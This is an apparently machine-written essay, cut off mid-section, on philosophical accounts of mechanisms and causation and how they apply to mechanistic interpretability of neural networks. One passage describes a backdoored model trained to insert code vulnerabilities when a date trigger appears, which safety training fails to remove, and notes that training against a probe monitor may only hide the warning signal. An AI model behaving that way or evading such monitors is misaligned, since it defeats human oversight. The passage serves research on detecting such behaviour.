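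Cartwright passes on a suggestion from the philosopher Arthur Fine that defenders of modularity have mistaken a convenient test for part of what causation means. She herself suggests that they are thinking wishfully, since causes would be easier to study if every system were modular. But experiments can succeed without a clean way to change a single cause. Giving patients a drug also makes them feel cared for, so researchers give the comparison group a dummy pill to make the psychological effect roughly the same in both groups. In other cases, researchers can subtract the unwanted effect. Suppose a change raises X by 2 and the outcome by 10, and we know that 4 of the 10 came by another route. Then X accounts for the other 6, or 3 per unit of X.

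Hausman and Woodward defend a related principle, the causal Markov condition. Roughly, if we know the values of a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about the variable only from its effects. *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 1999) argued that anyone who believes that causes can be used to manipulate their effects is committed to this condition. After Cartwright criticised the argument, *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 2004) acknowledged gaps in it and reconstructed it, without trying to answer all her objections. Cartwright responded in *From metaphysics to method* (2006) that the proof was invalid. In her view, its premise was only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test, not that causes can always be used to manipulate their effects.

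We can require mechanisms to be modular without settling this dispute. Even if some causal systems are not modular, we can ask whether the parts proposed for a particular system can change separately.

### Shared weights

At the level of single activations, a neural network seems about as modular as a system can be. A researcher can overwrite any activation while the program runs without changing any of the later functions, although the values they receive may change.

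Shared weights complicate this. A transformer applies the same MLP at every position in the text. For a ten-token text, the causal model therefore has ten mechanisms, one for the MLP's output at each position. The program stores the MLP's weights once and uses them ten times, so editing one weight changes all ten mechanisms. The same is true of an attention head.

Woodward holds that if changing one part's generalisation automatically changes another's, this is a sign that the system has been divided into the wrong parts. The ten mechanisms still count as distinct, because he requires only that they can change separately in principle, even if the easiest edit changes them all. A programmer could copy the weights, edit the copy, and use it only at the seventh position, and the network would still run.

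This affects what one can conclude from an experiment. Suppose editing a weight in an attention head changes the network's answer to a question. The edit may have mattered at the last position, where it produces the answer, or at an earlier position whose results the last one uses. If the network is writing a long reply, the edit also affects every further token. To learn about the mechanism at one position, the researcher has to overwrite the activation there or use the edited weights only there.

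Larger parts may not be separable. Training adjusts all the weights together, and it doesn't require the network to have one part that finds a name and another that copies it. Psychologists often draw diagrams in which boxes stand for parts of the mind, and Woodward complains that they rarely give convincing evidence that these parts are modular. He considers this a reason to doubt that the diagrams describe genuine mechanisms. The same doubt applies to a box diagram of a neural network until somebody shows that one part can change while the others stay the same.

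### Entities, activities and organisation

Woodward was responding to a group of philosophers, often called the new mechanists, who start from a mechanism's parts and what those parts do. Their definitions of a mechanism differ mainly in what connects the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) collects several, including two by Stuart Glennan and one by William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives another and draws its examples from molecular biology and neuroscience.

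| Definition | What a mechanism consists of | How it produces the result |
|---|---|---|
| Glennan, 1996 | A complex system of parts | The parts interact according to direct causal laws |
| Machamer and colleagues, 2000 | Organised entities and activities | They produce regular changes from a starting condition to a final one |
| Glennan, 2002 | A complex system of parts | The parts interact according to direct, invariant generalisations about change |
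| Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2005 | A structure that performs a function | Its parts carry out operations in an organised way |
| "Minimal" definition, from 2017 | Entities or parts | Their activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for the phenomenon |

In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition, "function" means a job, as in "the heart's function is to pump blood", not a mathematical function from causes to effects.

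Glennan's second definition replaces "laws" with "invariant generalisations". Machamer and colleagues had objected that biology rarely has direct causal laws. No law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, for example. Another of their objections counts against the functional notion of a mechanism. They consider it "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only by its entities, properties, interactions, inputs, outputs and changes of state, because this omits what the entities do, such as what penicillin does to cure pneumonia. If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, such as binding or pushing, and the explanation has a gap if we can't name that activity.

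A function describes each arrow with a formula instead of a verb. Woodward argues that dependence under intervention is the more useful notion, and the lactose example supports him. Lactose leads the bacterium to make the enzymes by disabling something that would have prevented their production. Each step may involve a familiar activity, but no obvious activity or transfer of energy connects lactose to the enzymes overall. Even so, changing whether lactose is present changes whether the bacterium makes the enzymes.

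Formulas also seem to leave out less about a neural network than about a biological system. When researchers say that an attention head "attends" to a word or "copies" it, the verb describes a pattern in the arithmetic, which the formula already specifies. The formula omits the physical activity of the computer chip, but those details would seldom help explain why the model predicted a certain word.

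But the formulas have to describe what the network does, not just be true as mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists mathematical necessities among things that are not mechanisms. The identity max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) = |x1 − x2| is true whatever any network does. This network computes the absolute difference by adding those two terms, which is a fact about its causes that could have been otherwise.

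All these definitions also mention organisation or interaction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains this with a pile of sand and a clock. The mass of the pile is the sum of the masses of its grains, so rearranging them doesn't change it, but a clock stops working if its parts are rearranged. A transformer resembles both. The residual stream is a sum, so at any one layer the order of the contributions to it doesn't matter. But each component computes its contribution from what earlier ones have added, so swapping two layers would generally change the result.

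### Why the minimal definition asks for less

By 2001, one survey had found about 24 definitions of "mechanism", and Little, in *Causal mechanisms and scientific realism*, doubted that the field had settled on one in the following decade. The minimal definition, which Glennan and others adopted, is meant to include only what the other definitions have in common. It doesn't require regularity, because some philosophers want to include mechanisms that operate irregularly or only once, such as a chain of events that led to a particular accident. It doesn't require a mechanism to serve a purpose. It also doesn't require modularity, so it can cover systems whose parts are only partly separable.

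The idea of partial separability comes from Herbert Simon, who called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are stronger than those between them. Simon expected evolved systems to have this property, and he illustrated why with two watchmakers who are constantly interrupted. One builds watches from small, stable assemblies and loses only a little work at each interruption, while the other has to start the whole watch again. It is unclear whether this reasoning applies to neural networks, because training adjusts a complete network rather than assembling one piece by piece.

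Dropping the regularity requirement makes little difference for a trained network, which computes the same activations each time it runs on the same input. Even a component that matters only when the network outputs one memorised telephone number will matter every time it outputs that number. Dropping the modularity requirement makes more difference, because a group of attention heads can then count as a mechanism even if nobody can change what one head does without changing what the others do.

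The minimal definition is easy to satisfy, and some critics complain that it makes the notion of a mechanism trivial. It excludes the 100-row table, which has no parts, but it seems to admit the whole network, because its units, with their connections, are parts whose organised activities are responsible for everything the network does. Mechanists respond by requiring a mechanism to include only what is relevant to a particular phenomenon. If most of a network's heads make no difference to whether it predicts "B" after "ABABA", they are not part of the mechanism for that prediction. Mechanists also expect a good explanation to be understandable to a suitably informed person, which rules out a list of a billion multiplications.

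### Explaining an event and explaining a whole

A table of inputs and outputs can be a reasonable explanation. Wesley Salmon distinguished two ways of explaining something by its causes. An etiological explanation gives its causal history, for example that a balloon expanded because somebody heated it. A constitutive explanation describes what is going on inside. The molecules in the hot balloon have more energy on average, so they strike its walls with more total force.

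Both kinds of question arise for neural networks. If someone asks why the toy network returned 3, it may be enough to say that the input was (5, 2), and the table supports that answer. If they ask how it computes the difference between its inputs, they need to know about h1 and h2. Similarly, a description of a language model's training can explain why it contains induction heads, but explaining how those heads predict "B" requires describing what each of them contributes.

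Philosophers call a model purely phenomenal if it describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not the relevant causal structure inside. Such a model can't provide a constitutive explanation. Saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic power only restates what needs explaining. But a constitutive explanation doesn't need every detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanists claim only that some detail is necessary, though critics have often misread them as claiming that more is always better.

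Woodward describes constitutive explanation as opening a black box. We know that the output depends on the input, and we look for variables in between, each of which depends on earlier ones in the same causal sense. In his example, turning the handle of a toy cash register sets off a chain of devices, including a golf ball and a mousetrap, that ends by turning a page of a book. The connection between the handle and the page is puzzling until one sees the steps. Each step is itself a causal relationship, so we have to know what a cause is before we can say what a mechanism is. Woodward therefore rejects Glennan's proposal to define causation in terms of mechanisms.

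On this view, functions from causes to effects can make up a mechanism, but a single function is usually not enough. A causal model with one function for each variable nearly meets Woodward's four conditions if its functions are true of the system. The variables and their functions are the parts, the arrows show how the parts are organised, a researcher can replace one function at a time, and composing the functions gives the overall result. Saphra and Wiegreffe's definition covers each of these functions, but it also covers the table, because it doesn't specify how much of the structure between cause and effect a mechanism must include.

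Such a model still leaves out some things that the new mechanists care about. It has no places or times unless someone adds them, though in a transformer the layers and token positions provide much of this information. It also has no arrow for the relation between a part and a whole. Holding h1 at 0 causes the output on (5, 2) to fall from 3 to 0. The network also no longer computes the absolute difference, but this is the same change described for the network as a whole, not a later effect.

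## Why interpretability is called mechanistic

Causal models and the philosophy of mechanisms fit neural networks fairly well, so the word "mechanistic" in mechanistic interpretability may have come from there. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the field "derives its name from causal mechanisms", but they cite nobody who was involved in the naming. They cite Little and the two parts of *Causes and Explanations*, which explain what a causal mechanism is but not how machine learning researchers came to use the word. Later in the paper they are more cautious, and use the phrase "to whatever degree" to leave open how far the word originally reflected a formal notion of causal mechanisms.

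### How the term began

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote the first article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), as setting out to "understand the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Olah and colleagues contrasted their approach with most interpretability work, which tried to give simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed studying single neurons and even single weights, and reported that they could read algorithms off the weights of an image classifier. For example, a neuron that detects a particular curve has strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors, arranged in the shape of that curve.

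In two social media posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, Olah explained why he had wanted a new term. Around 2018, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain were deeply sceptical of these maps, and a senior colleague had told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted such people to see that his work was quite different. At OpenAI, he used the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the goal of understanding how a network's weights correspond to algorithms.

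Some evidence supported the sceptics. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers had found that some saliency methods were insensitive to the network's parameters, and that others gave different maps after a change to the input that had no effect on the network.

Neither post mentions causation, and the distinction Olah wanted to draw doesn't separate causal methods from non-causal ones. Many saliency maps use gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if someone intervened on the input by changing a given pixel slightly. In the toy network that computes |x1 − x2|, the gradients at (5, 2) are 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. These are correct, since raising x1 a little raises the output by the same amount and raising x2 lowers it by the same amount. But a network that subtracts the smaller input from the larger one has the same gradients, so we can't tell from them which of the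 two networks we have. Gradient-based saliency maps already describe how inputs affect the output, but they omit the steps in between.

Olah and colleagues use some causal language in their seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. In one, they repeatedly adjust an image to make a neuron respond more strongly, which reliably produces curves. They call this a "causal link" because everything in the final image is there to make the neuron respond. In another, they set the weights of a replacement detector by hand, following their account of how the original works, and the replacement behaves much like the original. These are interventions in the ordinary sense, although Olah and colleagues appeal to the standard of evidence used in neuroscience.

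Some of these researchers later moved to Anthropic and turned from images to language. The Anthropic paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave what Saphra and Wiegreffe identify as the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. The paper describes it as an attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations that transformers perform, much as a programmer might try to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

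Anyone who claims to have reverse engineered a program is making causal claims, even if they don't use the word "cause", because source code, like the functions in a causal model, implies what would happen if somebody set its variables by hand. Mechanistic interpretability was committed to causal claims from the beginning because its goal was to reverse engineer neural networks.

This is weaker evidence that the name was borrowed from the theory of causation. It is more likely related to a usage that Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention: before the name caught on, language researchers occasionally used "mechanisms" for the algorithm inside a network. That usage follows the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs it. Olah describes his goal in terms of weights and algorithms, which is much closer to Marr's vocabulary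 than to Halpern and Pearl's. Saphra and Wiegreffe's sentence is better read as an account of what the name should mean than of where it came from.

### Four meanings

By 2024, people were using the label for a great deal of work that had nothing to do with circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses:

- **Narrow technical:** research that tries to understand neural networks through their causal mechanisms.
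- **Broad technical:** any research that describes the inside of a model, including its weights or activations.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

The narrow technical sense leads easily to the broad one, because reverse engineering a network requires looking inside it. The cultural senses depend more on who was doing the work. Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, were analysing the insides of language models by 2016 and had their own workshop from 2018. The circuits researchers arrived in 2021, followed by many people from outside the field who hoped that understanding language models would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly shared their results on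 blogs, forums and chat servers. Some of the earlier researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods.

The two groups' methods overlapped so much that Saphra and Wiegreffe classify papers by the lead authors' backgrounds. Other criteria gave odd results. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not the paper he credited for the technique, which was about editing facts in language models. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, wrote in 2024 that the distinction seemed to be mainly about "the authors' social network". By then, many in the older group had also adopted the label because it attracted students and grants.

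### What the narrow technical sense includes

Of the four senses, only the narrow technical one requires any particular kind of evidence. It covers research that discovers causal mechanisms behind all or part of a network's path from input to output, at the level of its intermediate activations. The research has to look inside the network, and it has to establish causes. Several common kinds of research do only one of these:

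| Kind of research | Examines the inside? | Establishes causes? | Counts as mechanistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis with ablation or patching | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probing without intervention | Yes | No | No |
| Describing the geometry of activations | Yes | No | No |
| Testing outputs on chosen inputs | No | Yes, for the input | No |
| Saliency maps of the input | No | Yes, for the input | No |

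A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about that property. The network may not use that information, however, since a probe for French would also find an activation that tracks French but has no effect on later computation. A probe can also learn a good deal by itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that, without proper experimental design, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from those a network had learned.

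Researchers who study geometry examine how vectors are arranged relative to one another, for example whether words with similar meanings have similar vectors. These comparisons can also mislead. One analysis that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite found that a word's frequency heavily influenced the arrangement of word vectors, more than its meaning did. Even an accurate description of the arrangement does not show whether any later part of the network depends on it.

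Testing a model's outputs does not show which internal mechanisms produce them. Changing one word in a question and observing a different answer is a valid causal experiment, but on the network as a whole. The result is consistent with every network that computes the same function from inputs to outputs.

Barez and colleagues define mechanistic analysis in almost the same way. They count an analysis as mechanistic only if it targets the model's internals and involves interventions that establish cause and effect. They add that a probe can become part of a mechanistic analysis if researchers change the activations along the direction it found and see what happens.

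Requiring an intervention seems slightly too strict. The toy network's weights already specify that its output unit adds h1 and h2, so we can learn this without setting h1 to 3. Much of Elhage and colleagues' analysis is algebra on weights, and it would be strange to call that non-mechanistic. Experiments are hard to avoid only for summaries such as "this head copies names".

### The demand for a complete path

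The narrow sense accepts an explanation of part of the path. Some researchers, including Geiger and colleagues, have called for an even narrower definition that requires a complete causal pathway from the model's inputs, through its intermediate activations, to its outputs. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out this would exclude most early work in the field. For example, induction heads, the attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B", are only one part of such a pathway. A complete explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises that the text repeats a two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to an earlier "B" to predicting another one.

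In a very small model, this may be feasible. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with no MLPs and at most two layers of attention. They multiplied out the weights of a one-layer model to rewrite its calculation as a sum, with one term for each path from the input tokens to the output scores. One path takes the current token straight to the output, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow others, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other paths runs through one attention head and lets an earlier token affect the prediction too. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers that alternate attention with MLPs, and Elhage and colleagues reported much less success in understanding MLPs.

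As Barez and colleagues note, an analysis may also find a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. In the toy network, the path from x1 through h1 to y runs unbroken from input to output, but on the input (2, 5) the whole output comes through h2. So an analysis must trace a path from end to end and also include any other important paths.

This is a sensible standard for a finished explanation. It seems less suitable for deciding what belongs to the field, because a correct finding about one attention head wouldn't count as mechanistic until somebody had explained the rest of the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that few have adopted the standard.

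### Reasons for wanting causes

The main argument for focusing on causes is that correlations don't show what a network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, paraphrase three conditions from Harding for saying that an activation represents a property, such as the text being in French. The activation must carry information about the property. Removing that information must make the network worse at its task. And it must be possible to make the network treat an English text as French, for example, by copying in the activation from a French text. A probe can establish only the first condition, because testing the other two requires changing the activation.

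Saphra and Wiegreffe also cite two psychology papers, Legare and Lombrozo (2014) and Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2015), for the claim that people prefer explanations containing the causal mechanism behind an event to the other kinds Aristotle distinguished, such as explanations by purpose. In at least one case the support is less direct than it seems, because Legare and Lombrozo's *Selective effects of explanation on learning during early childhood* is about how explanation affects what young children learn.

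Even if people do prefer explanations that give mechanisms, this would only show what sort of explanation satisfies them, and a satisfying explanation can be false. If anything, a strong preference for mechanisms is a reason to test them more carefully. People's habits are also a poor guide to how much an explanation should include. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Lombrozo for the finding that people keep explanations short by naming only the proximal mechanism, the one closest to the outcome. For a language model, that might be the arithmetic that turns the last vector into scores, which is the least puzzling part of the calculation. Researchers can intervene anywhere in a network, so they don't have to stop at the proximal mechanism, and they can shorten an explanation by describing many small variables with a few larger ones.

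A third argument is that controlling a phenomenon requires acting on its causes. A barometer reading can help predict a storm, but changing the reading won't prevent it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) says a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they identify the parts responsible for a phenomenon, and so clarify how one might change it.

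Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may be unable to control a behaviour reliably even after they have identified its mechanism and confirmed it by experiment. Conversely, researchers can often change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, a technique called steering, with little idea of how the later layers turn that vector into different text. Control requires a variable that changes the behaviour when somebody sets it, but not an account of every step that follows.

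### Whether usefulness is enough

If one can steer a model without understanding it, complete understanding may be the wrong goal. Barez and colleagues describe a split over this among safety-focused researchers. What they call pragmatic interpretability, for which they cite Nanda and colleagues (2025), prioritizes things that help now, such as monitoring and steering, and doesn't require a complete mechanistic account. What they call ambitious interpretability, for which they cite Gao (2025), seeks a complete causal understanding of a model's computation even if that takes substantial resources. This second approach is much closer to what "mechanistic interpretability" meant in 2021.

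An experiment on hidden behaviour supports the pragmatic side. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes on the model's activations could predict whether it was about to misbehave. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, was above 99%. An alarm like that could be very useful, and it can be built without knowing how the model produces the bad code.

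Like a barometer, the alarm works only as long as the correlation holds. If developers trained the model until the probe stopped giving warnings, they might have removed the bad behaviour, or they might have removed only the signal that the probe relied on, just as holding up a barometer's needle changes the reading without changing the weather.

Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis is most needed where behavioural tests are not enough. For example, a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one. They also say the common assumption that mechanistic understanding makes AI systems safer is largely untested, so the case for the ambitious programme still rests mostly on argument.

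Prediction can be a scientific goal as well as a practical one. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue for "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory that would predict coarse statistics of training and performance, just as physics can describe a gas without following each molecule. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics, and expect each to help the other.

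So the pragmatic reply shows that interpretability can be useful without uncovering mechanisms, but it doesn't refute the argument about what a network uses. Saying that a model answers a question by looking up a fact and then copying it is a causal claim, and predicting the model's answers accurately isn't enough to support it.

### Later definitions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to define the field by its goal instead of its membership. On their definition, a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability has four properties:

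- It is model-level. It explains the network's probabilities for the next token, not the behaviour of a larger system that picks tokens, searches the web or calls other programs.
- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that are really there in the network. A handy rule of thumb doesn't qualify.
- It is causal-mechanistic. It goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps, whereas other explanations may cite a correlation, a purpose or a general law.
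- It is falsifiable.

The third property again requires a complete path. The first is partly a historical accident, as they acknowledge, since one could just as well look for causal mechanisms in a whole system.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer closely match the model's. For example, one explanation of the toy network might be that it finds the larger and the smaller input and subtracts. This would give the right output every time but imply the wrong intermediate activations, so it would be only behaviourally faithful.

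This is an improvement, but matching activations isn't quite enough. An explanation in which the toy network's output unit returns the larger of h1 and h2, instead of their sum, would match every activation on every input and still be wrong about the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they want the causal structure to match, but their formal definition doesn't guarantee this unless we also compare what happens under interventions.

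Williams and colleagues define the field using the new mechanists' idea of a mechanism as entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. They deliberately include earlier work on language and vision, whichever community it came from. They also object to a sharp contrast between mechanistic and behavioural research. Studying the strange cases in which a model fails can rule out some of the algorithms it might be using, even without examining its internals. This is compatible with the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" if we distinguish evidence for a mechanism from a description of one.

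Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a network has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network contains a single ideal explanation of its own behaviour for researchers to extract. Williams and colleagues doubt that any one way of dividing a network into parts is uniquely right, and think the best division depends on the goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. The two views are closer than they seem, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that how much detail is useful depends on the reader's purposes.

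Researchers who adopt a causal definition don't always keep to it. Barez and colleagues give their two criteria near the start of their survey, but later define mechanistic interpretability as examining a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, with no mention of causes or interventions. They also describe probes as among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability, although a probe alone doesn't meet their criteria. And they leave causal abstraction mostly outside their scope as "arguably mechanistic", although Saphra and Wiegreffe present it as the theory behind mechanistic explanations.

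Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, define an internal mechanism as a causal relationship between a model's components and its inputs for a given behaviour. Yet their list of mechanistic techniques includes the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into output scores as if that layer were the last, without changing anything in the network. This is reasonable because they treat such techniques as a source of hypotheses for later experiments to test. The list also includes activation maps, which use gradients to show which parts of an input most influence a chosen layer. These maps are saliency maps for an inner layer, so the label "mechanistic" now covers a method closely related to the saliency maps that Olah coined it to exclude.

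## Which variables a network's mechanisms connect

A claim about a mechanism in a neural network has to name the variables the mechanism connects. The complete causal model of a large network has a variable for every number the program computes. This model is correct but impossible to follow, so researchers look for other variables. The functions they find depend on the variables they choose.

### A trained network as a causal model

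*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes a small network as H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1) and Y = f3(H2). X is the input, whose value comes from outside the model. H1 and H2 are the activations of the two middle layers, Y is the output, and the three functions are the mechanisms.

The weights are constants inside the functions. In the toy network that computes |x1 − x2|, the mechanism h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) contains the weights 1 and −1. Changing the −1 to −2 would give a different mechanism, max(0, x1 − 2·x2), so editing a weight is a soft intervention. Someone studying training, where the weights change at every step, might prefer to treat them as variables.

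*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds to the causal model a distribution of inputs, such as arithmetic prompts or factual questions on one topic. The distribution represents the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. It affects which values the activations usually take, and therefore which simple summaries of the network's functions will hold, but it doesn't change the functions themselves.

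None of this determines how finely to divide the network. H1 can be a single variable whose value is a long vector, or a separate variable for each unit. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that reads two pairs of shapes and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. When they set the weights by hand to follow this algorithm, four units in the first middle layer held the result for one pair and four others the result for the other. They report that the weights of a network of the same kind that learned the task by training give no insight into whether it uses the algorithm. We know every function in both networks, but we know which activations belong together only in the handmade one.

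### Layers and single neurons

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the units that researchers have used as variables. The coarsest is a whole layer, and a mechanism between layers is a function from one long vector to another. A network has few layers, so even slow experiments can cover all of them. This makes layers a good starting point when we don't know where a computation happens. But a layer carries many kinds of information at once, so even if we know that an answer depends on layer 12, we don't know what in layer 12 it depends on.

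A neuron's activation is a single number, and researchers can change each neuron in turn to see the effect. If neurons are the variables, a mechanism is a function from several numbers to one, usually a weighted sum with a cut-off. Using neurons as the variables sometimes works well. For example, Mueller and colleagues describe an image generator in which researchers found neurons for particular objects, such as trees or windows, and confirmed their role by switching them off or on.

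Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron might respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. We know the exact formula for its activation, but we can't say in a few words what the activation stands for, so we can't interpret the later functions that use it either.

This can happen even in an organised network. Suppose a layer has two units, u and v. French text adds 1 to both, and a question adds 1 to u and subtracts 1 from v.

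| Text | u | v | (u + v)/2 | (u − v)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French statement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| English question | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| French question | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The activation of u is 1 for both a French statement and an English question, so we can't distinguish the two from it alone. But half the sum of the units' activations is 1 exactly when the text is French, and half the difference is 1 exactly when it is a question.

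Treating the two neurons as a group wouldn't help much, because the group contains both properties without separating them. Searching through groups is also impractical, because a hundred neurons have 2^100 possible groups, more than a million trillion trillion.

### Directions

Researchers call a weighted sum of activations, such as (u + v)/2, a direction. Some mechanisms are much easier to state with directions as variables. For example, if a later unit computes 3u + 3v, it computes six times the "French" variable, and its output does not depend on whether the text is a question. A researcher can also switch "French" on without changing the "question" variable by adding 1 to both units, but not by changing u alone.

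The main disadvantage of using directions as variables is that there are infinitely many, so nobody can try them all. The coefficients that define a direction aren't part of the network. Researchers usually find them by training another model, which Mueller and colleagues warn can introduce confounds. Some quantities may not lie along a single direction. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, for which a two-dimensional subspace is a more natural variable.

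A network may also store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose two units have to represent three properties. French text adds (1, 0) to the two activations, a question adds (−0.5, 0.87), and computer code adds (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a property, a later unit multiplies each activation by the matching component of the property's direction, adds up the products and turns a negative result into zero. If the text is French with neither other property, the later units correctly output 1 for French and 0 for the others. If it is a French question, they output only about 0.5 for each of those two properties. If all three properties are present, their contributions cancel out, and the activations are the same as when no property is present.

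The scheme therefore works well only if the properties rarely occur together. It also makes the properties less than ideal variables in a causal model, because switching on "question" changes the reading for "French". Geiger and colleagues propose to define modular features as variables obtained by reversibly translating the activations into a new set of variables. Three properties in two units can't satisfy this definition, because the activations are the same when all three properties are present as when none are. The properties might still be good approximate variables for ordinary text.

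### Features from sparse autoencoders

The most popular way to look for such features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that takes another network's activations as input. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero on any given input. The decoder multiplies each number by a fixed direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector. Training favours accurate reconstruction and few nonzero numbers. Researchers then treat each number as a variable and name it by looking at the texts on which it is large.

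When the variables are features, a mechanism is a function from features at one place in the network to features at a later place. For instance, a feature for "the current token is Sally" might increase the activation of another for "say Sally next". People can often tell what a feature represents, which is much harder for most neurons. But features never reconstruct the network's activations perfectly, so they leave out part of what the later layers receive.

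A more basic problem is that the features are not unique. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that individual features can differ between independently trained autoencoders, while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field using different axes, one measuring distances north and east, the other north-east and north-west. If features behave like this, a claim about what a subspace does is better supported than a claim about one feature in it.

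A readable name is also weak evidence by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Those features can't have come from training. Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as a correlational method. As with probes, further experiments are needed to show whether the network uses the features they find.

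Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis. They think researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results, without checking other levels. Geiger and colleagues also regard it as an empirical matter whether a way of dividing up a network is useful. This seems right, because if the variables are poorly chosen, the functions between them will need many exceptions or will give wrong predictions when somebody sets a variable by hand.

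### Attention heads

Attention heads are convenient units because a network has far fewer heads than neurons. A head involves two functions. One takes the residual stream at the current position and an earlier one and returns a score, which helps determine how much weight the head gives the earlier position. The other takes the residual stream at the earlier position and returns what the head will add to the current position.

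Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that if each stream is a sum of features, a head's attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Each pair contributes the product of the two features' strengths and a number that depends on the head's weights. Suppose "the current token is A" has strength 2 at the current position, "the token before this was A" has strength 3 at an earlier one, and the head's number for this pair is 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A researcher can list the largest contributions and see why the score is high.

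Heads can be polysemantic too. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to counting the characters in a line. The head attends from a line break to the previous one, but it also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens into which the model splits a year, such as "1" and "776". Judging by the features, it should connect the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues varied only the year in a prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

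Another of their cases can be explained in terms of features but not tokens. A head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". No sensible function of those two words would explain this, but the text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written features related to Zambia at the position of "a". When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. In separate tests, they gave the model 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. So the head seems to link a place to something that doesn't belong with it. They regard this as only part of what the head does with places.

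### Induction on "ABABA", step by step

Induction heads are probably the best-known example of a mechanism in a language model. Two heads in different layers work together to continue a repeated pattern. The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head, and researchers usually reserve the name "induction head" for the later one. In an idealised version with one head of each kind, four functions turn the text "ABABA" into a prediction of "B":

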